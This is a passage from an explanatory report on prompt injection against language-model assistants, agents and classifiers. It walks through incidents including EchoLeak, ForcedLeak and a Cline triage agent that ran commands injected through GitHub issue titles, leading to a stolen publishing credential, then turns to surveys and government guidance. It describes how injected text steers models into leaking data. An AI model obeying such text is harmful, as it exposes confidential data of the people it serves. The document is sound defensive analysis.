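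Ravia says the classifier failed partly because there are few good collections of real injections to train on, while attackers can choose any topic, tone or language. More data might not solve the problem, because a request to collect some project files reads the same whether the sender means it for a colleague or for Copilot. A classifier that blocked all such requests would also block a lot of normal business email.

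Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call the attack the first real-world exploit of its kind. The product was real, but their timeline records no use of the attack outside the research. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, presumably based on its own logs, which outsiders can't check. A victim would have had little to report, because the researchers could make Copilot leave the email out of its answer, and at most a broken image would have appeared on the screen.

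Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. Ravia believes no setting would have prevented the attack, but according to Aim Labs' shorter page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options of this kind, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor to EchoLeak that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and less than a year later EchoLeak achieved the same result without a click.

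### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry form

Companies keep customer records in Salesforce's software and can use its Agentforce platform to build AI agents that work with those records. They can also put a form on their website for people interested in their products, and each completed form becomes a sales lead in the customer database. In 2025, the security vendor Noma Security showed that the form could carry instructions to an agent, a flaw it called ForcedLeak.

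Anyone who could find the form could submit text. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the hidden commands went into the form's description field, which holds about 42,000 characters. Few genuine enquiries need that much space, so a shorter limit would have caused companies few problems, although a short command would still have fit.

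The text had no effect until an employee asked an agent to process the lead, and the agent then treated the instructions as part of its task. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that in Noma's demonstration the agent collected email addresses from the customer database and sent them to an outside server. Despite the headline, the article describes only what an attacker could have done. The Hacker News (2025) gives the severity as 9.4 out of 10 and reports that every organisation using Agentforce with the enquiry form was affected.

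A list of trusted web addresses, not a text classifier, should have kept the data from leaving. The list included a domain that Salesforce had allowed to expire, so an attacker could have registered it and received the data there. Salesforce took the domain back and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Neither measure prevents an attacker from putting instructions in another lead.

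Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* relays advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions. The customer database keeps the injected text, so a company can find out this way whether somebody tried the attack, even if it can see no trace of the theft itself.

### Cline: a bug report and a stolen credential

Cline is an open-source AI tool for programmers. Users report faults by opening an "issue", a public message on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 21 December 2025, the company behind Cline added an automated triage step in which Anthropic's model Claude read, analysed and responded to each new issue. This setup resembles the wholesaler's shared mailbox, except that Claude could also run commands on the computer where the triage took place.

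In *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, Rizwan (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands there. The computer had only limited rights over the project, but it shared a store of temporary files with a second automated job, which published new versions at night and held the credentials to do so. An attacker whose issue title made the model run a command could leave altered files in the store for the nightly job to load.

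Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and tested it on a copy of the project. *Clinejection*, which he published as adnanthekhan, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ran the injected command in every attempt. The issue title went straight into the prompt, and no separate classifier checked it. The injected text looked like a routine technical notice, and following such notices is part of a triage agent's work. This may explain why the success rate was so much higher than the very low ones Anthropic reports for its later models on a benchmark.

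Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried to reach the company four more times over the next five weeks and got no useful answer. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage within half an hour. Cline also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, where it publishes its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the still-valid credential to publish an altered version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline withdrew the altered version after about eight hours. Rizwan states that no user data was taken and that OpenClaw is harmless.

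*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) bases the figure in its title on about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one programmer or automated system can download a program several times. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considers the overall impact low, partly because the altered version did not start OpenClaw's background service. The potential damage was far greater. Khan points out that the same nightly job held credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had about five million installations, and that a malicious update would have run with each user's full permissions.

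The theft of the npm credential is therefore real, but its link to the triage model is an inference. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and calls the triage "the most obvious path", but says he can't be sure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the triage. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) is more definite, dating the theft to 27 January and tracing it to injected issue titles. It finds the evidence consistent with a security researcher showing off, because the same person had earlier broken into a project that invites such attempts. If so, this was an unauthorised demonstration on a live system with real users.

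### What the repairs changed

In all three cases, the attacker needed a model that read outsiders' text, a way to reach confidential information through that model, and a way to send the information out. Microsoft and Salesforce mainly blocked ways of sending it out. Their assistants still read outsiders' text alongside confidential data, because customers buy them to do that. Cline removed its triage model and plans to let any replacement read text but not run commands.

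Blocking one way of leaking data works only until somebody finds another. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how researchers at the security vendor Radware made ChatGPT leak data from a connected Gmail inbox with a single email. OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to change web addresses, which had carried the stolen data. One of the researchers then found a way to send the data out through addresses that ChatGPT did not have to change, and called the attack ZombieAgent. OpenAI had to make a second fix. The wholesaler's classifier cannot leak data this way as long as it can only return a label.

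The dates show how long each flaw stayed open after its discoverer had reported it.

| Flaw | Reported to the company | Repaired | Made public | Known theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | None |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | None reported |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | None reported |
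| Cline | 1 January 2026 | 9 February 2026, last credential 17 February | 9 February 2026 | One npm credential |

Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI each fixed the flaw before it became public. Cline had 39 days between Khan's report and his article. If the theft happened on 27 January, it came 26 days after the report and 13 days before the article, so the article can't have tipped off the thief, and a prompt reply to Khan would probably have prevented the theft. Secrecy offered little protection anyway, because other researchers had already publicly described the same configuration mistake.

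### How often it happens

These reports can't show how often confidential data leaks this way, because they include only flaws that someone looked for, found and chose to publish. Researchers mostly study well-known products, and a small company that lost its customer list through an assistant it built itself might never find out, let alone report it.

Microsoft's report that it found no thefts through EchoLeak limits how high the theft rate could be, but the limit depends on how many thefts Microsoft would have noticed. Reddy and Gujral put the number of businesses using Copilot at more than 10,000 by mid-2024. If 10,000 were open to the attack and Microsoft would have noticed every theft, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. The limit rises to 0.3% if Microsoft would have noticed only one theft in ten, and to 3% if it would have noticed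 one in a hundred. Nobody outside Microsoft knows which of these is closest. Even if no thefts occurred, the result would apply only to the months when hardly anyone knew of the flaw.

The Cline incident shows how easily a credential theft can stay hidden. On 11 February the company told Khan that it had replaced all its credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. Its npm control page showed no active credentials. The day before, an anonymous email had claimed that stolen credentials still worked, and Khan had passed the claim on to Cline. The company found the live credential only after the thief had used it to publish something. If the thief had not done so, Cline might still believe it had deleted that credential.

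Severity scores rate how bad an attack could be, so they don't fill the gap. For EchoLeak, GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The ratings differ on whether an attacker could reach beyond the affected component and whether the attacker could alter data as well as read it. The same record contains an automated forecast from November 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft repaired the flaw, that puts the chance of someone exploiting it in the following month at about 7%.

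## Surveys of organisations that use language models

Incident reports describe single cases, so they can't show how many organisations use language models to sort text, how many have been attacked or how many have any protection. Surveys collect answers from hundreds or thousands of organisations, but the large ones mostly cover "AI" and "attacks" in general, and organisations can only report attacks they noticed.

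### Who answered

The most carefully sampled survey is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research firm Ipsos drew a random sample of businesses and charities and questioned most of them by telephone. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, draws on executives, security leaders and academics, and its description of the method doesn't mention random sampling. Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to companies, asked security leaders about attacks on their AI systems.

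IBM publishes a yearly report on the cost of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). The organisations studied come from 16 countries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). All of them had suffered a breach.

| Survey | Who answered | Period | Who ran and paid for it |
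|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses and 1,085 charities | August to December 2025 | Ipsos, for DSIT and the Home Office |
| World Economic Forum | 804 people in 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives | August to October 2025 | The Forum, with Accenture |
| IBM | 602 organisations with a breach | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | Ponemon Institute, for IBM |
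| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders on several continents | March to May 2025 | Gartner |

### How many use such classifiers

DSIT asked businesses which statement best described their use of AI tools, "at any level and for any task". Of all UK businesses, 21% had adopted some tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Among large businesses, 45% had adopted some. These figures cover all kinds of AI tools, including chatbots that draft letters and classifiers that sort invoices.

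The share of UK businesses that use a language model to label text would therefore be at most 21% if respondents always knew what was inside the software they buy, but they probably don't. In the survey, 45% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them. Presumably most of these receive their email through a filter, and some email filters now contain language models.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Darktrace, covers more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries. Darktrace's summary of the report cites another survey, in which 78% of participants said that their organisation used generative AI in at least one business function. Company size explains part of the gap, since 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten. But the figure for large UK businesses is still only 45%, so the rest of the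 gap must come from the wording, the countries or the kind of person who answers such surveys.

The World Economic Forum came closest to asking about classifiers in its survey. It asked organisations whether they had implemented "any AI-enabled tools" to meet their cybersecurity objectives, and 52% said they used them to detect phishing and other email threats. Respondents could select at most three of six uses. The shares add up to 228%, and 77% of organisations used AI for at least one use, so adopters selected 2.96 uses on average and nearly all of them reached the limit. Some may have left out email filtering to select another use, so the true share could lie anywhere between 52% and 77%.

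Some of these filters may also be conventional classifiers with no language model in them. In DSIT's 44 in-depth interviews, by contrast, most organisations said, when prompted, that they did not use AI for cyber defence. The answers probably depend a lot on whether respondents think of a spam filter as AI.

### Which attacks they report

DSIT read businesses a list of attacks and asked which had happened to them in the past 12 months. The published list includes ransomware, phishing, impersonation and unauthorised access to files, but has no item for attacks that mislead an AI system. If the wholesaler's classifier passed a false invoice, the accounts manager would have to choose phishing or impersonation, and the answer would be the same as one from a business with no classifier. Someone who did recognise the manipulation could choose "any other types" of attack, but only 2% of businesses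 chose that option for any reason.

The survey's figure for phishing, 38% of businesses, has a related problem. DSIT defines phishing as staff receiving fraudulent emails or arriving at fraudulent websites, so a message that a filter stopped before anyone saw it would not clearly count. The figure therefore gives some indication of how many businesses have filters that miss phishing, but not of whether the senders did anything to mislead those filters.

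Gartner asked a more specific question. Of the 302 security leaders, 32% said their organisation had experienced a prompt-based attack on an AI application, and 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure behind generative AI applications. The first category would include a command hidden in an invoice, or a customer talking a sales chatbot into a discount. It would probably exclude a job applicant's hidden list of skills, because the list contains no command.

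IBM's figure sounds similar but is a share of organisations that had been breached, not of all organisations. In its press release on the 2026 report, IBM (2026) states that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the share as 21% of all breaches, up from 13% a year earlier. If 5% of all organisations had a breach in a given year (an invented figure), about 1% of all organisations would have had one involving their AI.

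The rise from 13% to 21% is also uncertain because some of it may come from companies getting better at noticing breaches. In the earlier edition, IBM (2025) found that a further 8% of organisations did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI in this way. If all of them had been breached, which is unlikely, the 2025 share would already have been 21%.

In the World Economic Forum's most prominent figure on the subject, 87% of respondents said that AI vulnerabilities had increased as a cyber risk. The Forum's report states that these respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, but the survey asked only whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and 77% also said that fraud and phishing had increased. The figure measures respondents' opinions and doesn't count attacks. When the survey asked chief executives which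 security issue around generative AI concerned them most, 30% chose data leaks and only 15% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves, the category that would include an evaded classifier.

### Smaller surveys of practitioners

Academic and industry researchers have asked practitioners more precise questions than the large surveys do, but in much smaller samples. For *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations before chatbots were common, and 25 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. This is a useful baseline for awareness, but 28 interviews can't give a rate for industry as a whole.

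Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They compared the access that attackers have in research papers with the access that practitioners said outsiders have to their systems, and found that the papers often assumed too much. This supports the doubts about laboratory attacks that need hundreds of queries. A survey can establish this well because practitioners know whether outsiders can query their company's model, even if they have never noticed an attack.

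### What the attacks cost

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports an average cost of $5.89 million for breaches involving prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. About 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and IBM divides these among several types of attack. The average for prompt injection may therefore be based on a few dozen cases, and a handful of very expensive ones could change it considerably.

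The bigger problem is that IBM's average only counts attacks that ended in a breach, so it leaves out injected commands that achieved nothing. If the wholesaler used $5.89 million as the loss for each of its three harmful errors a day, its expected loss would be almost $18 million a day, which is absurd for three wrongly paid invoices.

Joos (2026), writing in The Decoder, reports from the same study that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million and those without it $4.70 million. For these two to average out at $4.99 million, about 46% of the breaches must have involved AI, more than twice the 21% in which attackers targeted AI systems. "Involving AI" must therefore cover more than attacks on AI systems, perhaps including breaches in which the attackers themselves used AI, so the $5.33 million is not the average cost of an attack on a company's classifier.

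DSIT's cost figures are far lower than IBM's. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and 95% of businesses put it at £4,000 or less. DSIT counts every phishing email that staff received, whereas IBM studies data breaches serious enough to investigate. Rare large losses also raise the averages that IBM reports but hardly affect DSIT's medians.

The most useful survey figures for the wholesaler are on fraud that follows from a cyber attack. DSIT's question covers paying attackers on the basis of false information, such as a fake invoice, as well as misuse of the company's bank cards and a few other frauds. About 3% of UK businesses had experienced at least one such fraud in the past year. The median perceived cost was £110, and one case in ten cost £12,000 or more. As in the risk chain, most cases cost little and a few cost a great deal, though DSIT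 doesn't record whether a classifier had let the message through.

The World Economic Forum's figure for invoice and payment fraud is 37%. Respondents answered for themselves and for anyone in their professional or personal network, so dozens of them could have reported the same defrauded company. The gap between this figure and the 3% figure is largely due to how the question was asked.

### What protection they have

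DSIT asked businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI whether they had specific cyber security practices to manage its risks. Only 24% did. Based on DSIT's sample sizes, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The group includes businesses that did not yet use AI. The 24% amounts to 7.4% of all businesses, and even if all of these already used AI, no more than about 35% of users would have such practices.

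According to the report, a further 38% of businesses were planning to introduce these practices within 12 months, but these businesses had only answered that they "may" do so.

Among the World Economic Forum's respondents, 64% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, including 40% who reviewed them periodically and 24% who did so only once. Another 29% had no process and 7% didn't know, and the report's headline chart combines these two groups as "no". A one-time review gives the operator of a classifier little protection, because attackers change their wording and vendors change their models.

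IBM found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI. On its own, this figure proves little, because many organisations without such a breach lack them too. In the same study, only 40% of all organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. Combining the two figures with the 21% gives a rough comparison:

$$\frac{0.21 \times 0.92}{0.60} \approx 32\% \qquad \frac{0.21 \times 0.08}{0.40} \approx 4\%$$

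About 32% of the organisations without access controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 4% of those with them. Hindsight may explain some of the difference, since a company that has just been breached is more likely to judge its controls inadequate.

But access controls restrict who can log in to a model or change it. The wholesaler's fraudster needs no access, because the company itself feeds his email to the classifier. Controls on what the model can open or send would limit the damage from an injected command, but they would not help against a wrong label. None of these surveys covers measures that would help, such as checking account numbers against supplier records or testing the classifier with reworded fraud messages.

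### Who benefits from the answers

IBM sells security software, and its article on the 2026 report ends with links to its products. One of the report's main findings is that breaches cost companies using AI and automation in their security operations $1.93 million less on average. IBM attributes this difference to the tools. But companies that buy them probably also have larger security teams and better backups, and comparing averages alone can't separate these effects.

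A follow-up to the same study may have been skewed by who answered. In the original research, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach. When Ponemon went back to the group in May 2026, 85% planned to spend more after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyber attacks. It would be odd if reading about AI had alarmed companies more than an actual breach. Only 456 of the 602 organisations took part the second time, and those most worried about AI may well have been the most willing to answer. If none of the others planned an increase, the share would be 64% again, though some of them almost certainly did.

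Darktrace, which sells AI-based security, headlines its survey with the finding that 92% of security professionals are concerned about the impact of AI agents. Concern is easy to report, and a figure as high as 92% barely distinguishes one organisation from another. The World Economic Forum's partners in its cybersecurity work include the vendors Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, as well as IBM. Gartner (2026) lists prompt injection among four threats where attackers hold a significant advantage, but that is its analysts' judgement, not a survey result.

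Vendors can run honest surveys, and they have good reasons to ask about new threats before governments do. Distortion is more likely to come from the choice of questions than from false figures. The questions tend to be about worries and spending plans, and are seldom about failed attacks.

The UK government has no product to sell through its Cyber Security Breaches Survey, and it publishes the questionnaire, sample sizes and margins of error. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) does not communicate uncertainty as clearly as it should, and recommended that it state margins of error plainly. DSIT also warns that organisations may miss attacks, and that those with serious incidents may be less willing to take part.

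### Gartner's 32%, worked through

Suppose the wholesaler's security manager reads that 32% of organisations have had a prompt attack on an AI application and wants to know what this means for the shared mailbox. The smallest uncertainty is sampling error, which with 302 respondents is about 5 percentage points either way, giving a range of 27% to 37% if the sample was random.

If nobody raised a false alarm, the 32% of organisations that reported an attack could be all of those attacked, or every organisation could have been attacked and only about a third noticed. The résumé data suggest that many organisations miss attacks. Zhang and colleagues found a hidden command in about one résumé in 1,400. At that rate, an employer that screens 540 résumés a year has a 32% chance of receiving at least one, and an employer that screens 5,000 has a 97% chance. Nearly all large companies that screen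 résumés with AI should therefore be reporting attacks from job applicants alone. Some of the 302 organisations surely don't use AI for hiring, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 68% that reported no such attack.

The manager also can't tell from Gartner's 32% what kind of application was attacked or whether the attacks worked. The figure combines chatbots that anyone on the internet can talk to with accounts mailboxes, which attract far fewer attempts.

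Even accurate yes-or-no answers would not show how many manipulated messages each organisation receives, which is the number that matters most. Suppose two wholesalers both answer yes and are counted in the 32%, but one receives a single manipulated message a year and the other receives 50 a day. With the invented figures from the risk chain (30% mislabelled, 20% of those missed by later checks and €400 lost per case), the first can expect to lose €24 a year and the second €438,000.

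The figure gives the manager a reason to check whether the mailbox is under attack, but it cannot be used to set a budget. A survey would be more useful if it asked organisations how many messages they had checked by hand, how many of those somebody had manipulated, and how many of the manipulated ones had the wrong label. Few organisations could answer today, because they would first have to draw a random sample of accepted messages, which the wholesaler's clerk also needs.

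## What government cybersecurity guidance says

Government cybersecurity agencies advise organisations without waiting for such counts. Their specialists read about published attacks, reason about how the systems work and recommend precautions. This expert judgement can be sound even when nobody has measured the risk, but the wholesaler can't use it to work out how much money a precaution would save, because hardly any of the guidance contains a success rate.

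### What the agencies base their advice on

In July 2023, the BSI warned about indirect prompt injection, in which a command reaches the model through an email, website or document rather than from the user. It called this an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into other applications. According to the 2024 report by Alt and colleagues, which covers 28 risks, some risk may remain even after an organisation takes every measure in the report.

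In November 2025, the BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, a guide with a checklist for developers and security officers. According to *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a summary on the website of the German crime prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, the BSI compiled the guide from public sources and checked that the measures already exist in tools or software libraries. This check shows that companies can obtain the measures, but not how many attacks they stop. The BSI expects the attacks to change as quickly as the models do and tells readers to keep up through their own research.

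NIST's taxonomy has the broadest evidence behind it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) based the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They describe the limits of common defences but don't recommend a tolerable level of risk, because that depends on how a system is used.

The British government's *AI Insights* page on prompt risks, updated in March 2026, mentions no study or incident. David C of the NCSC bases his argument mainly on how language models work.

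The main new guidance of 2026 is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote together. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance is about AI agents and illustrates the risks with invented scenarios, which show how an attack could work but are not evidence that one has happened.

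The agencies agree on a lot, but they did not reach their views independently. The NCSC co-wrote the joint guidance, and the BSI took the term "evasion attack" from NIST. Alt and colleagues, David C and the six agencies all refer to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks.

The technical standard ETSI TS 104 223, from a European standards organisation, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. David C aligned his advice with it, and the six agencies list a newer European Standard with the same title, EN 304 223, among their resources. The wholesaler could write such a standard into its contract with a software supplier. However, a supplier can follow the required security practices and still have a classifier that lets through many false invoices.

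### Why the NCSC expects models to stay confusable

David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. The software adds each candidate's CV to the prompt containing the operator's instructions. One candidate has hidden an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview. If the model complies, he has influenced the software's output without having access to it.

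Security specialists tend to see prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, and David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, so specialists may expect prompt injection to have a similar fix. But developers fixed SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, and a language model has no such separation to enforce. Training the model and marking which text is data only make it less likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

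He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. For example, the wholesaler's fraudster isn't allowed to open a supplier account, but a model with that permission could open one because of a sentence in his email. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix this by making the program check who made the request, but a language model can't reliably identify who a request came from.

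An operator should therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and plan for the consequences. David C writes that the possible damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He prefers safeguards outside the model, in ordinary software that applies the same rule however persuasive the text is. He adds that a language model may not suit the task if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

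For these limits, he recommends a rule from a discussion on the social network X. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A model that reads email from strangers should therefore have only the tools that the company would give a stranger.

Applying the rule strictly would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would have lost access to confidential files as soon as it read the stranger's email. Strict application would also have stopped Copilot from comparing a supplier's emailed offer with the contract on file, which is the kind of work companies buy it for.

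The rule is also harder to apply to labels than to tools. The model in the CV example has no tools and only produces a score. A candidate has no right to put himself on the interview list, so under a strict reading the model's score couldn't put him there either, and a recruiter would have to read every CV. Under a looser, more practical reading, the model may sort documents, but a person or an independent check has to approve anything the sender could not have done himself.

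Models have become much better at resisting commands since David C wrote this in December 2025. Claude Opus 5 obeyed 0.2% of single attempts in the benchmark that Anthropic reported. If the wholesaler's 50 manipulated messages a day all contained a command, about one would still succeed every ten days at that rate, and a model with broad privileges could then do as much damage as an older model. His other warning, that a wave of breaches may follow as it did with SQL injection, has less support so far, because public reports describe many flaws but very few confirmed thefts.

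### Do the BSI and the NCSC disagree about filters?

In *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a blog post for the IT company ayedo, Hussain writes that the BSI's November 2025 guide groups its measures into four levels: the model and its inputs, the data and the environment in which the system runs, its connections to other systems, and the organisation around it. The first level includes content filters, which check the model's input and output. But David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

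The two positions are compatible because a list of phrases is only one kind of filter. The NCSC is also one of the six agencies that, in the joint guidance, recommend "prompt injection filters and semantic analysis" and describe input controls as a partial remedy.

The BSI also starts with measures other than content filters. Hussain names three in the BSI's suggested baseline. The operator should minimise the actions that the model can trigger, label the data that it generates and make the basis of its decisions traceable, and use structured prompts that separate the operator's instructions from outside text.

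Test results support putting limits on actions first. Even PIGuard, a trained detector, missed many adaptive attacks. A list of phrases would presumably do worse, and it would miss most of the hidden additions to résumés, which contain no command. It could still serve as an alarm, because an invoice containing an instruction for software to ignore its instructions is worth checking, but attacks could still occur without triggering it.

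According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the BSI warns that even the top AI providers struggle to defend against these attacks. David C advises buyers to be wary of vendors who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces it.

Operators also shouldn't rely on attackers not knowing how the prompt is laid out. The *AI Insights* page gives the example of placing the outsider's text above the instructions, so that a command to ignore "the above" doesn't apply to them. An attacker will expect this and word the command differently.

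Filtering a model's output is usually difficult too. Alt and colleagues point out that an attacker can ask for the answer in code, which the filter may not recognise. A classifier with four labels is an exception, because ordinary software can reject any answer that isn't one of the four.

### Advice on misspelt and reworded text

Most of the recent guidance concerns commands. Older publications are more helpful to operators dealing with misspelt or reworded messages.

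| Guidance | Injected commands | Misspelt, disguised or reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| Alt and colleagues, 2024 | Mark off outside text, limit the model's rights | Correct spelling and look-alike characters, train on altered texts |
| Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025 | A separate category, under generative AI | Train on altered examples, use certified or formally verified models |
| David C, December 2025 | Limit privileges, mark off outside text, keep logs | No advice |
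| *AI Insights*, March 2026 | Check inputs and outputs, test continuously | No advice |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Limit privileges, filter, require human approval | Train on adversarial examples |

The six agencies mention in one sentence that carefully crafted inputs can cause misclassification in critical security settings. Hussain's summary of the BSI's newest guide divides attacks into those that use coherent text, such as a plain command or a role-play, and those that use text a person can't understand, such as an encoded command or a string of optimised characters. A polite, correctly spelled invoice with a false account number doesn't clearly fit either group, because it contains no command and no strange characters.

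Alt and colleagues give the most practical advice on perturbation. They suggest checking inputs for spelling errors, look-alike characters and invisible text, and using lists of synonyms. Software can also group words by meaning and give the classifier the same representation for every word in a group. If "pay", "remit" and "transfer" are in one group, a fraudster gains nothing by swapping one for another. However, the classifier also loses real differences between words, and a careless grouping of "payment" with "refund" would send messages to the wrong clerks.

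They also note that the same failures happen by accident, because a model can misread text with many spelling mistakes, technical terms or foreign words. A classifier that treats unusual text as suspicious may therefore mistake a small supplier who writes in broken English for an attacker. The wholesaler should include such suppliers in its tests, since it would otherwise see only the attacks that the measure stops and not the suppliers it wrongly flags.

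Vassilev and colleagues are the most sceptical about defences. They describe how researchers broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one, and how others bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs. Three approaches have held up: adversarial training, certificates based on random changes to the input, and formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically. The first two make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the third needs a lot of computing power. Most of this research concerns images, so it is a better guide to which claims to distrust than to how well a defence will work on text such as invoices.

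None of these measures detects a plain lie. For that, it is useful to compare the text with something the sender didn't write, as InjectDefuser does with its list of genuine domains. Alt and colleagues recommend checking outputs with critical consequences against additional sources where necessary, and the six agencies recommend confirming critical details against multiple sources.

### What the mailbox classifier may read and trigger

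The classifier needs only the incoming message and its attachments, not the ledger, the supplier records or other people's messages. The wholesaler has to compare the account number on an invoice with the one on file, but ordinary software can extract the number, look it up and report "match" or "no match". The model never receives the number on file, so a command in the invoice can't make the model reveal it.

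*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, presents a paper that the agency wrote with Germany's BSI. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported its publication in August 2025. "Zero trust" means that no user or program gets access just because it is inside the company's network. The paper's recommendations include limiting a system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

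The label should only move a message to a queue. If the model returns anything but one of the four labels, the message should go to a person. The six agencies recommend this kind of default, in which a system stops and asks for help when it is uncertain. It also keeps attackers from benefiting when they provoke a refusal or a garbled answer, which counted as a success in the tests on phishing pages.

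By David C's test, the worst a confused classifier can then do is let an outsider choose the queue for their message. That is a nuisance in three of the queues, but in the "invoice" queue it can lead to a payment, so that queue needs the strongest checks behind it.

The wholesaler should also avoid automatic replies that differ by label. If the software answers "Thank you for your invoice" within a minute, the fraudster learns how his message was labeled and can revise it until it gets the label he wants. Alt and colleagues suggest limiting the number of prompts to hinder such trial and error. A limit per email address would achieve little because new addresses are free. Account numbers are harder to replace, so the wholesaler could hold every message that contains an account number used in a known fraud.

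A model that opens supplier accounts or sends email needs much tighter control. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. In another scenario, an agent that sorts customers' support requests keeps using the permissions it received at start-up. Software outside the model should therefore check permission each time the agent tries to act.

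The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Handling an accounts mailbox is risky and sensitive, so on a plain reading the wholesaler shouldn't let the model open accounts. The advice is not really aimed at a classifier that only returns a label, because it takes no actions. The agencies also explain how several agents and a person should jointly approve high-stakes actions, presumably because they expect many organisations to use agents for such work anyway. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the warning about combining autonomy, tools and privileges, but also encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cybersecurity.

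### Which decisions need a clerk

The BSI's 2024 report strongly advises organisations to limit a model's rights and to review outputs that could have critical consequences. It treats asking a user to confirm a critical action as optional. The six agencies are firmer on this point and want to prevent AI agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval.

If 3,000 messages a day are labeled "invoice" and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all would take 100 hours, more than twelve clerks could do in a working day. The wholesaler therefore has to choose which messages to check, and that choice matters more than the approval button.

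If a clerk reviews only the messages that a classifier is unsure about, the review would miss attacks that make the classifier confident a message is harmless. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that uses this kind of review. Researchers examined 4,600 pages that its image classifier had marked as uncertain and found that 100 of them, about 2%, had been deliberately manipulated, mostly with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring. Pages that fooled the detector completely would not have been in this group, because the detector would have been sure they were harmless.

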